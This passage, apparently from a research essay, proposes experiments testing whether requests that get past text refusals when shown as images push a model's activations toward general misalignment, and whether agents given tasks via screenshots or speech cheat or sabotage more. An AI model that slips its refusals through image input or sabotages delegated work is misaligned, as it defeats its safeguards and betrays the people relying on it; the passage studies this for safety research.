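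Researchers could use such a representation as a test. They would take requests that a model refuses as text but answers when they are presented as images, and measure whether the images move its activations toward general misalignment. If they do, the failed refusals have something in common with harmful behavior that the model initiates itself. If the images only reduce movement along the refusal direction, they have probably disabled a safeguard without changing the model's other dispositions.

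A more direct test would involve no harmful requests. An agent would receive the same legitimate task twice, once through text and once through screenshots or speech, with the same opportunity to cheat or sabotage the work each time. Researchers would then compare models with similar abilities and similar amounts of safety training, and check whether those with the largest gaps in refusal also behave worst in the image and speech versions. Anthropic's pilot tests of Claude on graphical interfaces come close to this design, but they measured help with misuse, so the harmful aim still came from the user.
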